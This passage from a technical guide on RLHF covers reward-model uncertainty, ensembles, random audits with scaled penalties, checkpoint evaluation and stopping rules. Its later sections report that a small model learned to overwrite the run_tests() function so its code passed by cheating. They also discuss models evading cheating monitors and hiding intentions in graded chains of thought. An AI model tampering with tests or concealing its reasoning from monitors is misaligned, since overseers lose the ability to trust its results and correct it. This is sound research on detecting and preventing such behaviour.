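The tax-form team can test how the score relates to a quality it cares about before it buys the rest of its crowd comparisons. Suppose it wants answers to admit when the tax depends on facts the user has not given. For each of 100 prompts from its best-of-N pilot, it pairs the highest-scoring of 150 candidates with a random candidate. An expert then judges only which answer is more open about missing facts, at a total cost of 1,200 dollars. Suppose the random candidate wins 65 times. If selection had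 no effect on openness, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time, so selecting by score probably reduces openness.

The team then moves 6,000 dollars from crowd comparisons to this quality, including the cost of the test. The remaining 4,800 dollars would buy only 400 expert comparisons, which is too few to train a separate reward model, since Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000. The team instead spends 3,600 dollars on 300 expert comparisons to test an automated judge and 1,200 dollars on running the judge. The judge checks whether an answer names the missing fact and explains how that fact would change the tax, because counting caveats would reward the policy for adding them everywhere.

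The team still has 30,000 crowd comparisons. According to Aouad and colleagues' theory, giving up the other 6,000 reduces the possible gain by only about 1% and lowers the suggested KL budget from 5.3 to 5.1 nats. But the team chose its original budget of 4 nats for a score that ignored openness, so it should repeat the pilot with the judge's verdict added to the score before using the larger budget.

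## Whether to discount an uncertain score or pay for a check

A KL budget limits all answers alike, but a reward model scores some answers accurately and others barely better than chance. When a score is uncertain, a developer can lower it as a precaution or pay for a more careful judgment.

Suppose a developer's beliefs about the quality of two answers are normal distributions, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for answer A, and a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for answer B. If these beliefs are accurate, choosing B gives 1.2 on average, while a cautious developer who chooses A gets 1.0. A perfect check of B raises the average to 1.32, because the developer can switch to A whenever B turns out to be worse. Checking B is worth about 0.12. Checking A is worth less than 0.001, because the result would rarely change the choice.

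### A worst-case score

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a discount for uncertain scores. They replace the single score with a belief, a probability distribution over the answer's quality. They then imagine an adversary who can swap this belief for a worse distribution $Q$, but incurs a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $Q$ from the belief. The worst-case score is the lowest possible sum of the average quality under $Q$ and this penalty.

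The adversary's best choice is an exponential tilt toward low quality. For a normal belief with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this tilt only moves the mean down by some amount $m$. The KL divergence of such a move is $m^2/2\sigma^2$, so the total is

$$\mu - m + \frac{\beta m^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

It is smallest at $m = \sigma^2/\beta$, which gives a worst-case score of

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

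At $\beta = 0.5$, answer A scores 0.99 and answer B scores 0.95, so A wins in spite of its lower mean.

| $\beta$ | Worst-case score of A | Worst-case score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 1.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ here as in the KL penalty, so a stronger reward comes with a larger discount. They chose this for simplicity and note that the two coefficients can differ. The choice matters because B wins whenever the caution coefficient is above 0.6. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test which value works best in training.

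The mathematics alone does not justify caution. Starting from a different assumption, the same paper derives a score of $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$, which rewards uncertainty and would put B at 1.45. If the beliefs are accurate, a developer who cares only about average quality should ignore the variance and choose B.

One reason to discount uncertain scores is that most reward models do not produce accurate beliefs, and choosing the highest-scoring answer favors answers they overrate. In the earlier example, scores for the unfamiliar 1% of answers had an error variance of 24, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates had an expected gold reward of only 0.55. With $\beta = 0.5$, the discount takes 24 points off the score of every unfamiliar answer. A familiar answer then scores highest almost every time, and the expected gold reward rises to 3.2. The discount works here only because the developer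 knows which scores are unreliable.

### Ensembles of reward models

To identify unreliable scores, developers usually train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty.

The spread of scores across models can be misleading, because only the gaps between a model's scores for answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Two models can differ on every score and still agree completely about which answers are better. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty about the gap in score between two answers to the same prompt.

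*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways of combining reward models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three approximate the worst-case score. If eight of ten models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it 0, the mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.64.

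| $\beta$ | Exact worst-case score | Mean minus variance/(2$\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.6 |
| Near zero | 0 | Falls without limit |

As $\beta$ decreases, the exact score moves from the ensemble's mean toward its lowest score. The variance formula is a good approximation when $\beta$ is large, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it scores the answer far below what any ensemble member gave it. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the variance. With five models, the typical error is 71%, so a discount that should be 0.25 could easily come out at 0.1 or 0.4.

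In Coste and colleagues' experiments, ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. When the researchers corrupted 25% of the training labels, best-of-N still overoptimized against the ensemble's mean score, but not against its lowest score or its variance-penalized score. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to avoid a decline.

Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not end it, because all the members made similar errors that the policy could exploit. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning.

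#### Why disagreement misses shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this limit. Averaging the scores of $J$ models works like averaging $J$ ratings, which shrinks the individual part of the error but not the shared part. The models' expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the average, is

$$\frac{J-1}{J} \times \text{individual variance}$$

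The shared part does not appear in the disagreement. The table compares two four-model ensembles in which each model has an error variance of 1.25.

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.94 |

The ensemble with less disagreement is more than three times as inaccurate. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect the error that an ensemble's members share, because the scores would be identical if that error were real quality. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

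They also tested five judges on school math problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem from a very small language model. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score across all five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using a single judge did on average. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. None of the more elaborate rules, including using the lowest score and penalizing variance, was reliably better than the plain mean. In another of their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

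*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports a worse result from training a policy on the lower of two scores from reward models of different families. Compared with training on the ordinary reward, the answers were much longer and a separate judge preferred them less often. The results of Coste and colleagues therefore don't show that using the lowest score works in general. They added random label errors, the kind on which ensemble members are most likely to differ.

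### Checking a random share of the answers

Suppose that a developer scores every answer cheaply and then judges a random share $q$ of them carefully. For each checked answer, the developer divides the correction by $q$ and adds it to the cheap score:

$$\text{score} = \text{cheap} + \begin{cases} (\text{careful} - \text{cheap})/q & \text{if the answer was checked} \\ 0 & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

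A check happens with probability $q$ and adds $(\text{careful} - \text{cheap})/q$ to the cheap score, so the average addition is $\text{careful} - \text{cheap}$. The average score therefore equals the careful score, even if the cheap score is badly biased. For example, if the cheap score is 1, the careful score is 0 and $q$ is 5%, the answer gets 1 point 95% of the time and −19 points 5% of the time, an average of 0.

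The price is noise. The addition for one answer has a variance of $(1-q)/q$ times the squared correction, and averaging over answers gives

$$\text{added variance} = \frac{1-q}{q} \times \text{mean squared correction}$$

The table shows the result for corrections with a root-mean-square size of 0.5.

| Share checked | Weight on each correction | Added variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 12.25 |
| 5% | 20 | 4.75 |
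| 20% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.25 |

Statisticians use the same idea, called prediction-powered inference, to estimate a system's average quality from many quick scores and a few careful ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the quick score by a factor $\lambda$. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and a good choice of $\lambda$ makes it less noisy. For example, if the quick score is the careful score plus an independent error, and the careful score and the error both have mean zero and the same variance, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 halves the mean squared correction compared with $\lambda = 1$.

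#### How many answers to check

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, ask whether a fixed budget should buy many answers with noisy rewards or fewer with precise ones. Random checks allow anything in between. Let an answer and its cheap score cost $a$, a check cost $k$, the careful scores have variance $v$, and the mean squared correction be $m$. If the noise in the gradient is proportional to the variance of the reward, the share that gives the most precision for the money is

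$$q = \sqrt{\frac{m}{v-m} \times \frac{a}{k}}$$

as long as $m$ is less than $v$ and the result is below 1. With $v = 1$ and $m = 0.25$, a developer should check about 18% of answers when a check costs ten times as much as an answer, and about 5% when it costs 120 times as much. In the second case, random checks reach the precision of checking everything for a third of the money.

#### Which answers to check

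The developer can also check some answers more often than others and divide each correction by the rate at which that answer is checked. For a given budget, the variance is lowest when each answer's rate is proportional to its expected root-mean-square correction. An additional check then reduces the variance equally for every answer, because the reduction is proportional to the squared correction divided by the squared rate.

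Suppose that 8% of answers have corrections of typical size 1.5 and the other 92% have corrections of about 0.28, which again makes the mean squared correction 0.25. With an overall rate of 5%, the developer should check 20% of the first group and 3.7% of the second. The added variance then falls from 4.75 to 2.5 with the same number of checks.

The developer can estimate these sizes from earlier checks, but errors in the checks inflate the estimates. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a careful judgment is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the cheap judges. They propose having two independent checkers judge the same answers, then averaging the product of their corrections, which cancels the noise.

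Uncertainty estimates can also help decide which answers to check, as Xu and colleagues found with a reward model that compares pairs of answers. They measured how far each pair was from the model's training data and sent the most unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower language model that reasons before giving a verdict. They didn't count uncertainty that came from two answers being nearly equal, because a better judge might not resolve it. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test of preference judgments.

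| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending the uncertain 9% to the judge therefore did slightly better than sending a random 43%. The researchers also trained policies with about 18% of comparisons going to the judge. On difficult prompts, the win rate was 29.8% when the judge received uncertain pairs and 28.5% when it received random ones, compared with 28.1% without the judge. These gains are small, and results on another benchmark were mixed.

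Some uncertainty estimates are less useful. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which the spread of an ensemble's predictions was only weakly related to its errors, and using that spread to choose training data worked no better than choosing at random.

Xu and colleagues replace the reward model's verdict with the judge's and do not divide by $q$. Pairs on which the reward model is confident never go to the judge, so the method does not correct the mistakes it makes on them. A developer who expects shared errors should also check at least a small random share of the confident answers.

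### Rare checks with heavy penalties

Dividing by $q$ makes a correction much larger than the error when few answers are checked. A checked answer that was overrated by 1 point loses 20 points when 5% of answers are checked and 50 points when 2% are.

The economist Gary Becker analyzed this tradeoff for crime in 1968. As *Audit Games* (2013) summarizes his work, a society has to balance the harm from crime against the costs of preventing, detecting and punishing it. Inspection is expensive and a larger fine costs little more than a small one, so in his model it is better to inspect rarely and fine heavily, which keeps the expected fine the same. In this table, a check costs 12 dollars and the penalty always averages 1 point per overrated answer.

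| Share checked | Penalty | Cost per 1,000 answers | Variance of the penalty | Chance that eight overrated answers all escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | $240 | 49 | 85% |
| 5% | 20 | $600 | 19 | 66% |
| 20% | 5 | $2,400 | 4 | 17% |

Rare penalties, as in Becker's proposal, make the gradient noisier, and a policy can learn to produce overrated answers from many unpenalized examples before it receives its first penalty. These problems arise even though a policy in training is risk-neutral, which would otherwise seem to make it well suited to the proposal.

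*Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested these three combinations in three 600-step training runs each. The rate at which a judge preferred the policy's answers rose by 3.9 percentage points from the rarest checks to the most frequent (95% interval roughly 1.6 to 6.5). If only the expected penalty mattered, all three would have worked equally well. The additional information from the checks accounted for only 1.4 points at the 5% rate, so the paper attributes most of the benefit of checking to deterrence. It also tested aiming the checks at answers with a high disagreement score. The policy could have learned to avoid checks by staying below the threshold, but it did not do so on a large scale.

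#### Clipping and normalization

Clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range, is one of two common features of training that weaken heavy penalties. Suppose the range is −5 to 5, and an answer scores 1 on a quick evaluation and 0 on a careful one. If 20% of answers are checked, its score after a check is −4, within the range, and its average reward is 0 as intended. If only 5% are checked, its score after a check should be −19, but clipping raises it to −5. The policy then receives an average of 0.70 for the overrated answer, compared with 1 if there were no checks.

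The other is normalization, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight receives a penalty and the other seven have equal scores, the penalized answer's advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 5 points or 500, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. If the other seven scores differ, the penalty also shrinks the differences between their advantages. With a penalty of 20, a 1-point gap between two of the scores becomes a gap of about 0.15 in advantage.

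Rescaling over a whole batch has a similar effect. If a share $b$ of all answers deserves a very large penalty, the average penalty per such answer after rescaling is about $\sqrt{q/b}$, however large the original penalty was. A developer can therefore increase it only by checking more often. With $b$ at 10%, the average is 0.45 at a check rate $q$ of 2% and 1.4 at a rate of 20%. A developer can avoid the problem by subtracting the mean without dividing, or by adding the corrections after the normalization.

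#### When the checker responds to the penalty

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes another obstacle, which arises when a developer trains the checker (the auditor) as well as the policy (the solver). In a simple version, cheating gains the solver 1 point, a check costs the auditor $12, and catching a cheat is worth $120 to the auditor. With a penalty of 5 points, the solver is indifferent about cheating when the auditor checks 20% of answers. With a penalty of 20 points, that rate falls to 5%. But the auditor is indifferent about checking when 10% of answers are dishonest, whatever the penalty. Heavier penalties therefore lead to fewer checks and the same amount of cheating. A developer who fixes the rate of checks in advance avoids this problem.

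### Training with imperfect checkers

How much a developer gains from checks depends on whether the policy can exploit the cheap score's errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes errors that it cannot exploit. The paper treats training with pass-or-fail rewards as competition between ways of answering, and finds that the outcome depends on

$$J = 1 - \text{rate of wrong acceptances} - \text{rate of wrong rejections}$$

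If $J$ is positive, correct answers gradually take over, and noise mostly changes how long this takes. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

*Checking the Checkers* collects experiments that partly support this. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a math benchmark, compared with 76% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though correct answers still earned 0.4 more reward on average than incorrect ones. Random errors also lower the final result when training has a fixed length or a KL penalty.

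Errors that the policy can trigger are much more harmful than errors it can't trigger. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 86% to less than 1%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

The same researchers tried using an expensive, perfectly accurate checker on some training steps. Using it on every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The difference may be explained by average rewards. A wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.9 on average if every tenth step is accurate and 0.5 if every second step is, while a correct answer earns 1. Training therefore only weakly favors the correct answer when every tenth step is accurate. Dividing corrections by $q$ would bring the wrong answer's average down to 0 at either frequency,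 but would add noise.

Other results support selecting which problems to check. In a study that used a model's own majority vote as the reward, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

Cai and colleagues tested a mixture of a rule-based math checker and a small language-model judge. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

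| Model | Rules only | Judge only | Rules, with judge rechecking rejected answers | Rechecks used to correct the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The judge was more expensive than the rules but made a worse reward. Letting it overrule rejections helped only one of the four models. The method in the last column instead uses the same rechecks to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers. If the rate is 20%, accepted answers get a weight of 0.2 in the gradient and rejected ones get −0.8. A correct answer is accepted 80% of the time and rejected 20% of the time, so its average weight is zero, while a wrong answer's average weight is negative. The results were better, probably because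 a mistake by the judge now slightly changes the estimated rate instead of rewarding a particular wrong answer.

The researchers apply these weights after GRPO's normalization, which would cancel any correction that only shifts and stretches the rewards.

### Checks for the tax-form team

Suppose the tax-form team's policy will produce 100,000 answers during training. Having experts check 20% of them would cost 240,000 dollars, so the team needs a cheaper careful score. It sets up an automated judge that reads the relevant tax rules before scoring each answer and costs 5 cents per answer. The results of Cai and colleagues give the team a reason to test this judge first, which it can do on its 200 audited pairs without buying new labels.

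If the judge passes and producing an answer costs half a cent, the formula for $q$ gives a checking rate of about 18%. The team rounds this up to 20% and spends 1,000 dollars of its 8,000-dollar reserve. If corrections on deductions and credits are as large as those of the 8% group above, the team should check 80% of the answers on that subject and 15% of the others. No correction then has a weight above 7, so most penalties stay within a moderate clipping range.

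The team also trains five reward models on its comparisons to discount unfamiliar answers. At 4 nats, $\beta$ is about 0.35, so the worst-case formula would subtract 1.4 times the variance. Five models give only a rough estimate of the variance, so the team repeats its best-of-N pilot with no discount, half the discount and the full discount, and keeps the version whose winners the panel likes best.

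## Checking during training, and when to stop or collect new evaluations

A policy that trains against random checks can learn to satisfy the checker as well as raise the cheap score, so a team also needs a measure that never enters the reward. Before training, the team should budget for this measure, choose the KL distances from the reference policy at which to apply it to saved copies of the policy (checkpoints), and decide which result will end the run. If the score rises between two checkpoints while the reserved measure falls, the team has to stop, weaken the reward or collect new comparisons.

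### Keeping a measure out of the reward

The reserved measure needs both new prompts and a new judge. Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that new prompts can expose a policy that has memorized particular cases and a new judge can expose one that exploits the old judge's general preferences, but neither change alone exposes both problems.

Bai and colleagues used an early version of this check in a 2022 study at Anthropic. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. The method needs no extra ratings, but each reward model learns from only half the data. It can detect errors specific to one half, such as memorized wrong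 labels, but not a misunderstanding that all the raters share.

### How large the reserve should be

With $n$ independent comparisons, a measured win rate $p$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Comparisons | Standard error near 50% | Cost at 12 dollars each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | $1,200 |
| 400 | 2.5 points | $4,800 |
| 2,500 | 1 point | $30,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many evaluations. Reducing it to 1 point would use half of the tax-form team's budget, so the team has to settle for detecting larger changes.

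Comparing checkpoints directly with each other can save money. Suppose an earlier checkpoint beats the reference policy 60% of the time and a later one beats it 57% of the time. Measuring each with 400 comparisons takes 800 in total, and the 3-point difference has a standard error of 3.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the later checkpoint would beat the earlier one 47% of the time. A direct test with 400 comparisons costs half as much and measures this 3-point shortfall from 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points.

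Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of one, four tests have a 19% chance of at least one. When the team chooses the checkpoint with the highest score, that score also tends to overstate the checkpoint's quality. Among five equally good checkpoints, each measured with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score is on average 5.8 points too high. The team should therefore keep some prompts for a final test that is not used to choose the checkpoint.

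### What overoptimization looks like at the checkpoints

Wahi calculates exactly how score and quality diverge in a model with only five possible outputs. The score is nearly right for the three common outputs and far too high for the two rare ones.

| Output | Reference probability | Gold reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.92 |
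| E | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The exponential tilt stands in for fine-tuning. Applying it to these outputs gives the following averages:

| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average gold reward | Share of C | Share of D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 16% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 35% | 11% |
| 0.17 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 55% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 50% | 48% |
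| 0.05 | 2.66 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 20% | 80% |

At first the policy mostly replaces bad answers with C, the best output, so score and quality rise together. Later it replaces C with D and E, and the gold reward falls from 0.67 to 0.40 while the score keeps rising.

The start of the decline is hard to detect. If the gold reward were a pass rate, it would fall by 5 points between 1.15 and 1.69 nats. With 400 answers tested at each checkpoint, the standard error of that change would be about 3.4 points, so the team could easily miss it. By 2.66 nats the drop would be 27 points, which the team could detect with even 100 answers per checkpoint.

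Best-of-N reaches its highest gold reward, 0.68, with eight candidates. With 100 candidates the gold reward is 0.29, below the reference policy's. As the number grows further, the method almost always returns E and the gold reward approaches 0.10.

For prompt search, in which a developer revises the model's instructions instead of its weights, Wahi uses a family of policies that can shift probability along only one fixed direction, and only up to a limit. At the limit, the gold reward is still 0.60, because no policy in the family can concentrate entirely on E. Nothing guarantees that real prompts are limited in this way. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt copied vocabulary that an automated judge tended to approve. The share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

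#### A decline without a peak

The results differ a lot when the score's main error is on a common output. In a second version, output A is worthless but has a score of 0.90. Fine-tuning and best-of-N then lower the gold reward from the start. The restricted prompt family also does harm this time, ending with a score of 0.87 and a gold reward of 0.04. This policy is only 0.44 nats from the reference by the exact calculation.

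A team that waits for quality to peak would therefore miss this failure, and a small KL divergence would not rule it out. Wahi gives an upper limit on how much the gap between average score and average gold reward can widen. If the score's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, the limit is

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}}$$

For this policy, the limit is 0.44 and the gap widens by 0.39. The team should save the first checkpoint early and compare it with the reference policy.

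### Deciding when to stop

Quality can start falling while the score is still rising, so a leveling score does not mean that quality has leveled off. The stopping rule has to use the reserved measure, and the team should choose the rule before seeing any results.

The rule also needs a default for unclear results. Suppose the team compares each checkpoint with the previous one 100 times. It could continue training unless the newer checkpoint wins 41 or fewer comparisons, which would be strong evidence of a decline, or it could continue only if the newer checkpoint wins at least 51.

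| True win rate of the newer checkpoint | Chance of stopping if the team needs evidence of a decline | Chance of stopping if the team needs 51 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 24% | 87% |
| 50% | 4% | 54% |
| 55% | 0.3% | 18% |

Stopping only on evidence of a decline misses a fall to 45% about three times in four. Requiring 51 wins to continue sometimes ends a run that was still improving, but this loses little near the peak, where the remaining gains are small.

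Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries during training. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used for the inference it covers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also say that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, that someone outside the training team should write a report arguing against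 the safety case, and that each senior reviewer should have a veto. These rules are meant to prevent dangerous behavior, not a gradual loss of quality, but they also specify in advance who can stop a run and on what evidence.

#### What to do after stopping

The team should return to the last good checkpoint and read the highest-scoring answers from the bad one. If those answers share a recognizable fault, the team can buy new comparisons of such answers and refit the reward model. If the raters also like the fault, the team needs better instructions or different raters before it buys comparisons. If it finds no pattern or has no money left, it should keep the earlier checkpoint. Weakening the reward and continuing may achieve little more than keeping that checkpoint, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early.

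Planned KL distances are useful only if the team measures them correctly. As Tang and colleagues describe, developers often clip the logarithm of each answer's probability ratio to keep training stable. Suppose that 99% of answers have an average log ratio of 2 and the other 1% have a log ratio of 60. The true KL divergence is 2.58 nats. Clipping at 10 lowers the reported value to 2.08, and the missing half nat comes from the answers whose probability has grown most. The team should use unclipped values to schedule its checkpoints.

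### Why comparisons go out of date

A reward model learns from one set of outputs and then has to score others. The limit that Tang and colleagues derive for its error grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient. For the same mix of prompts, this coefficient is

$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\right]}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the training answers. The coefficient is 1 if nothing has changed. It grows quickly when training makes answers common that were rare in the data, because the reward model's average training error hardly depends on those answers. If the prompts change too, the limit includes another factor for that.

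The coefficient has simple formulas in two cases. For normally distributed scores and an exponential tilt, it equals $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-N with no repeated answers or tied scores, it equals $N/\sqrt{2N-1}$.

| KL divergence (nats) | Exponential tilt | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 55 | 8.6 |

These are worst cases, which occur only if the reward model's errors are concentrated on exactly the answers that have become more common. This is more likely to happen in training than by chance, because training favors answers that the reward model overrates.

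#### One large purchase or several rounds

A team can collect all its comparisons before training, or collect some during training on the partly trained policy's outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs.

We can compare the two plans by their coverage coefficients. Suppose a team aims for 4 nats with an exponential tilt and pauses at 2 nats to collect a share $w$ of its comparisons at that point. The final policy is much closer to the policy at 2 nats than to the reference, and its coverage coefficient relative to the mixed data is at most $\sqrt{1.99/w}$.

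| Share of comparisons bought at 2 nats | Largest possible coefficient at 4 nats |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

Even a small second round greatly improves the guarantee, provided the reward model fits the mixed data as well as it fitted the original data. If the squared training error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, matching the 10% row by collecting more comparisons of only the reference policy's outputs would take about 150 times as many. But these are worst-case limits, and the difference in actual quality may be much smaller.

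Partly trained policies also make faults easier to find. In the earlier example where 1% of answers were bad but highly overrated, training with $\beta = 2$ raised their share to 9%. A thousand comparisons contain 2,000 answers, so about 20 would be overrated before training and 180 after it. Raters can then correct a fault that was almost absent from the first dataset before it dominates the policy's answers.

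Buying some of the comparisons later barely affects the first reward model. With 24,000 comparisons instead of 30,000, the KL budget under Aouad's rule is only 0.2 nats lower. The bigger drawbacks are having to wait for ratings, refit the reward model and check it again. Answers from a trained policy may also be more alike, which makes pairs harder to judge. Pairing answers from different checkpoints can help.

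Choosing when to collect a second round involves a compromise. Collecting 10% of the comparisons at 3 nats instead of 2 lowers the largest possible coefficient at 4 nats from 4.5 to 3.4, but the policy then trains for longer on an outdated reward model. After each round, the policy adapts to the new reward model, so the team also has to test the policy again on the reserved measure.

### What an undetected error can cost

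*Steering RL Training* shows how quickly a model can find an error its developers missed. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. They left a loophole that let the model's code replace `run_tests()`, the function that decided whether the code passed. The prompt named the function but did not mention the loophole.

Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of answers. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and every run without a countermeasure ended in reward hacking. In the final evaluation, the trained models passed by cheating 79% of the time. Another 14% of the time, they solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. Rigged and real passes earned the same reward, so the reward could not reveal the failure. The researchers measured the cheating with a separate, complete set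 of tests that the model's code could not replace.

#### Penalizing or discarding suspected cheating

The researchers then tried two ways of using a monitor that flags suspected cheating. A penalty lowers the reward of every flagged answer by the amount given for a correct answer, while screening removes flagged answers from the update. They ran each version three times.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. The models trained with these methods also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Screening was less effective because it does not discourage related behavior. Attempts to replace the function kept increasing even though every successful cheat was discarded.

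Results with imperfect monitors varied widely. With a monitor of 90% simulated accuracy, one of the three penalty runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only 80% accurate during training but held the cheating rate at 0% when used for penalties. The researchers suggest it may have detected early signs of cheating. Across all monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Less accurate monitors also led to worse programming, especially with penalties, because they punished honest answers.

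A penalty for cheating can fail because it is too small. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a failed honest attempt earns 0.1 for its format, and the monitor catches 70% of cheating, then with a penalty of 1, cheating still earns 0.3 on average, more than an honest failure. The penalty has to exceed 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, for cheating to earn less.

Most runs either prevented cheating entirely or ended with a cheating rate of 40–60%. A developer who tried a countermeasure only once could therefore easily reach the wrong conclusion about it.

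Reward hacking can also lead to misbehavior on other tasks. *Steering RL Training* cites November 2025 work from Anthropic in which inoculation prompting reduced this spread during production training. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that exploiting loopholes is acceptable in that setting, so that it does not learn to see itself as breaking the rules. In the Qwen experiments, which measured only cheating on the programming task, the technique gave modest and inconsistent protection.

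### Why some measurements should stay unrewarded

Adding a monitor to the reward can prevent cheating, but it makes the monitor's later readings harder to interpret. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating, raises no false alarms and flags 0.9% of answers. The developer can infer that about 1% of answers involve cheating. After the model is trained to avoid these flags, a flag rate of zero could mean that cheating has stopped, or that the model now cheats in ways the monitor misses.

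The Qwen experiments contain some signs that the model was learning to evade the monitors, but there were too few runs to establish this. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one run, answers grew much longer, and the language-model judge was less accurate on long answers.

The same concern applies to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI reports that reasoning models often state there that they intend to cheat, which allows another model to flag them. But if training strongly penalizes such statements, models can learn to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

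OpenAI therefore aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It sometimes graded them by accident, and its report *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear decline in monitors' ability to detect misbehavior from the reasoning. OpenAI kept its policy because it expects that enough of this grading would make the reasoning less informative.

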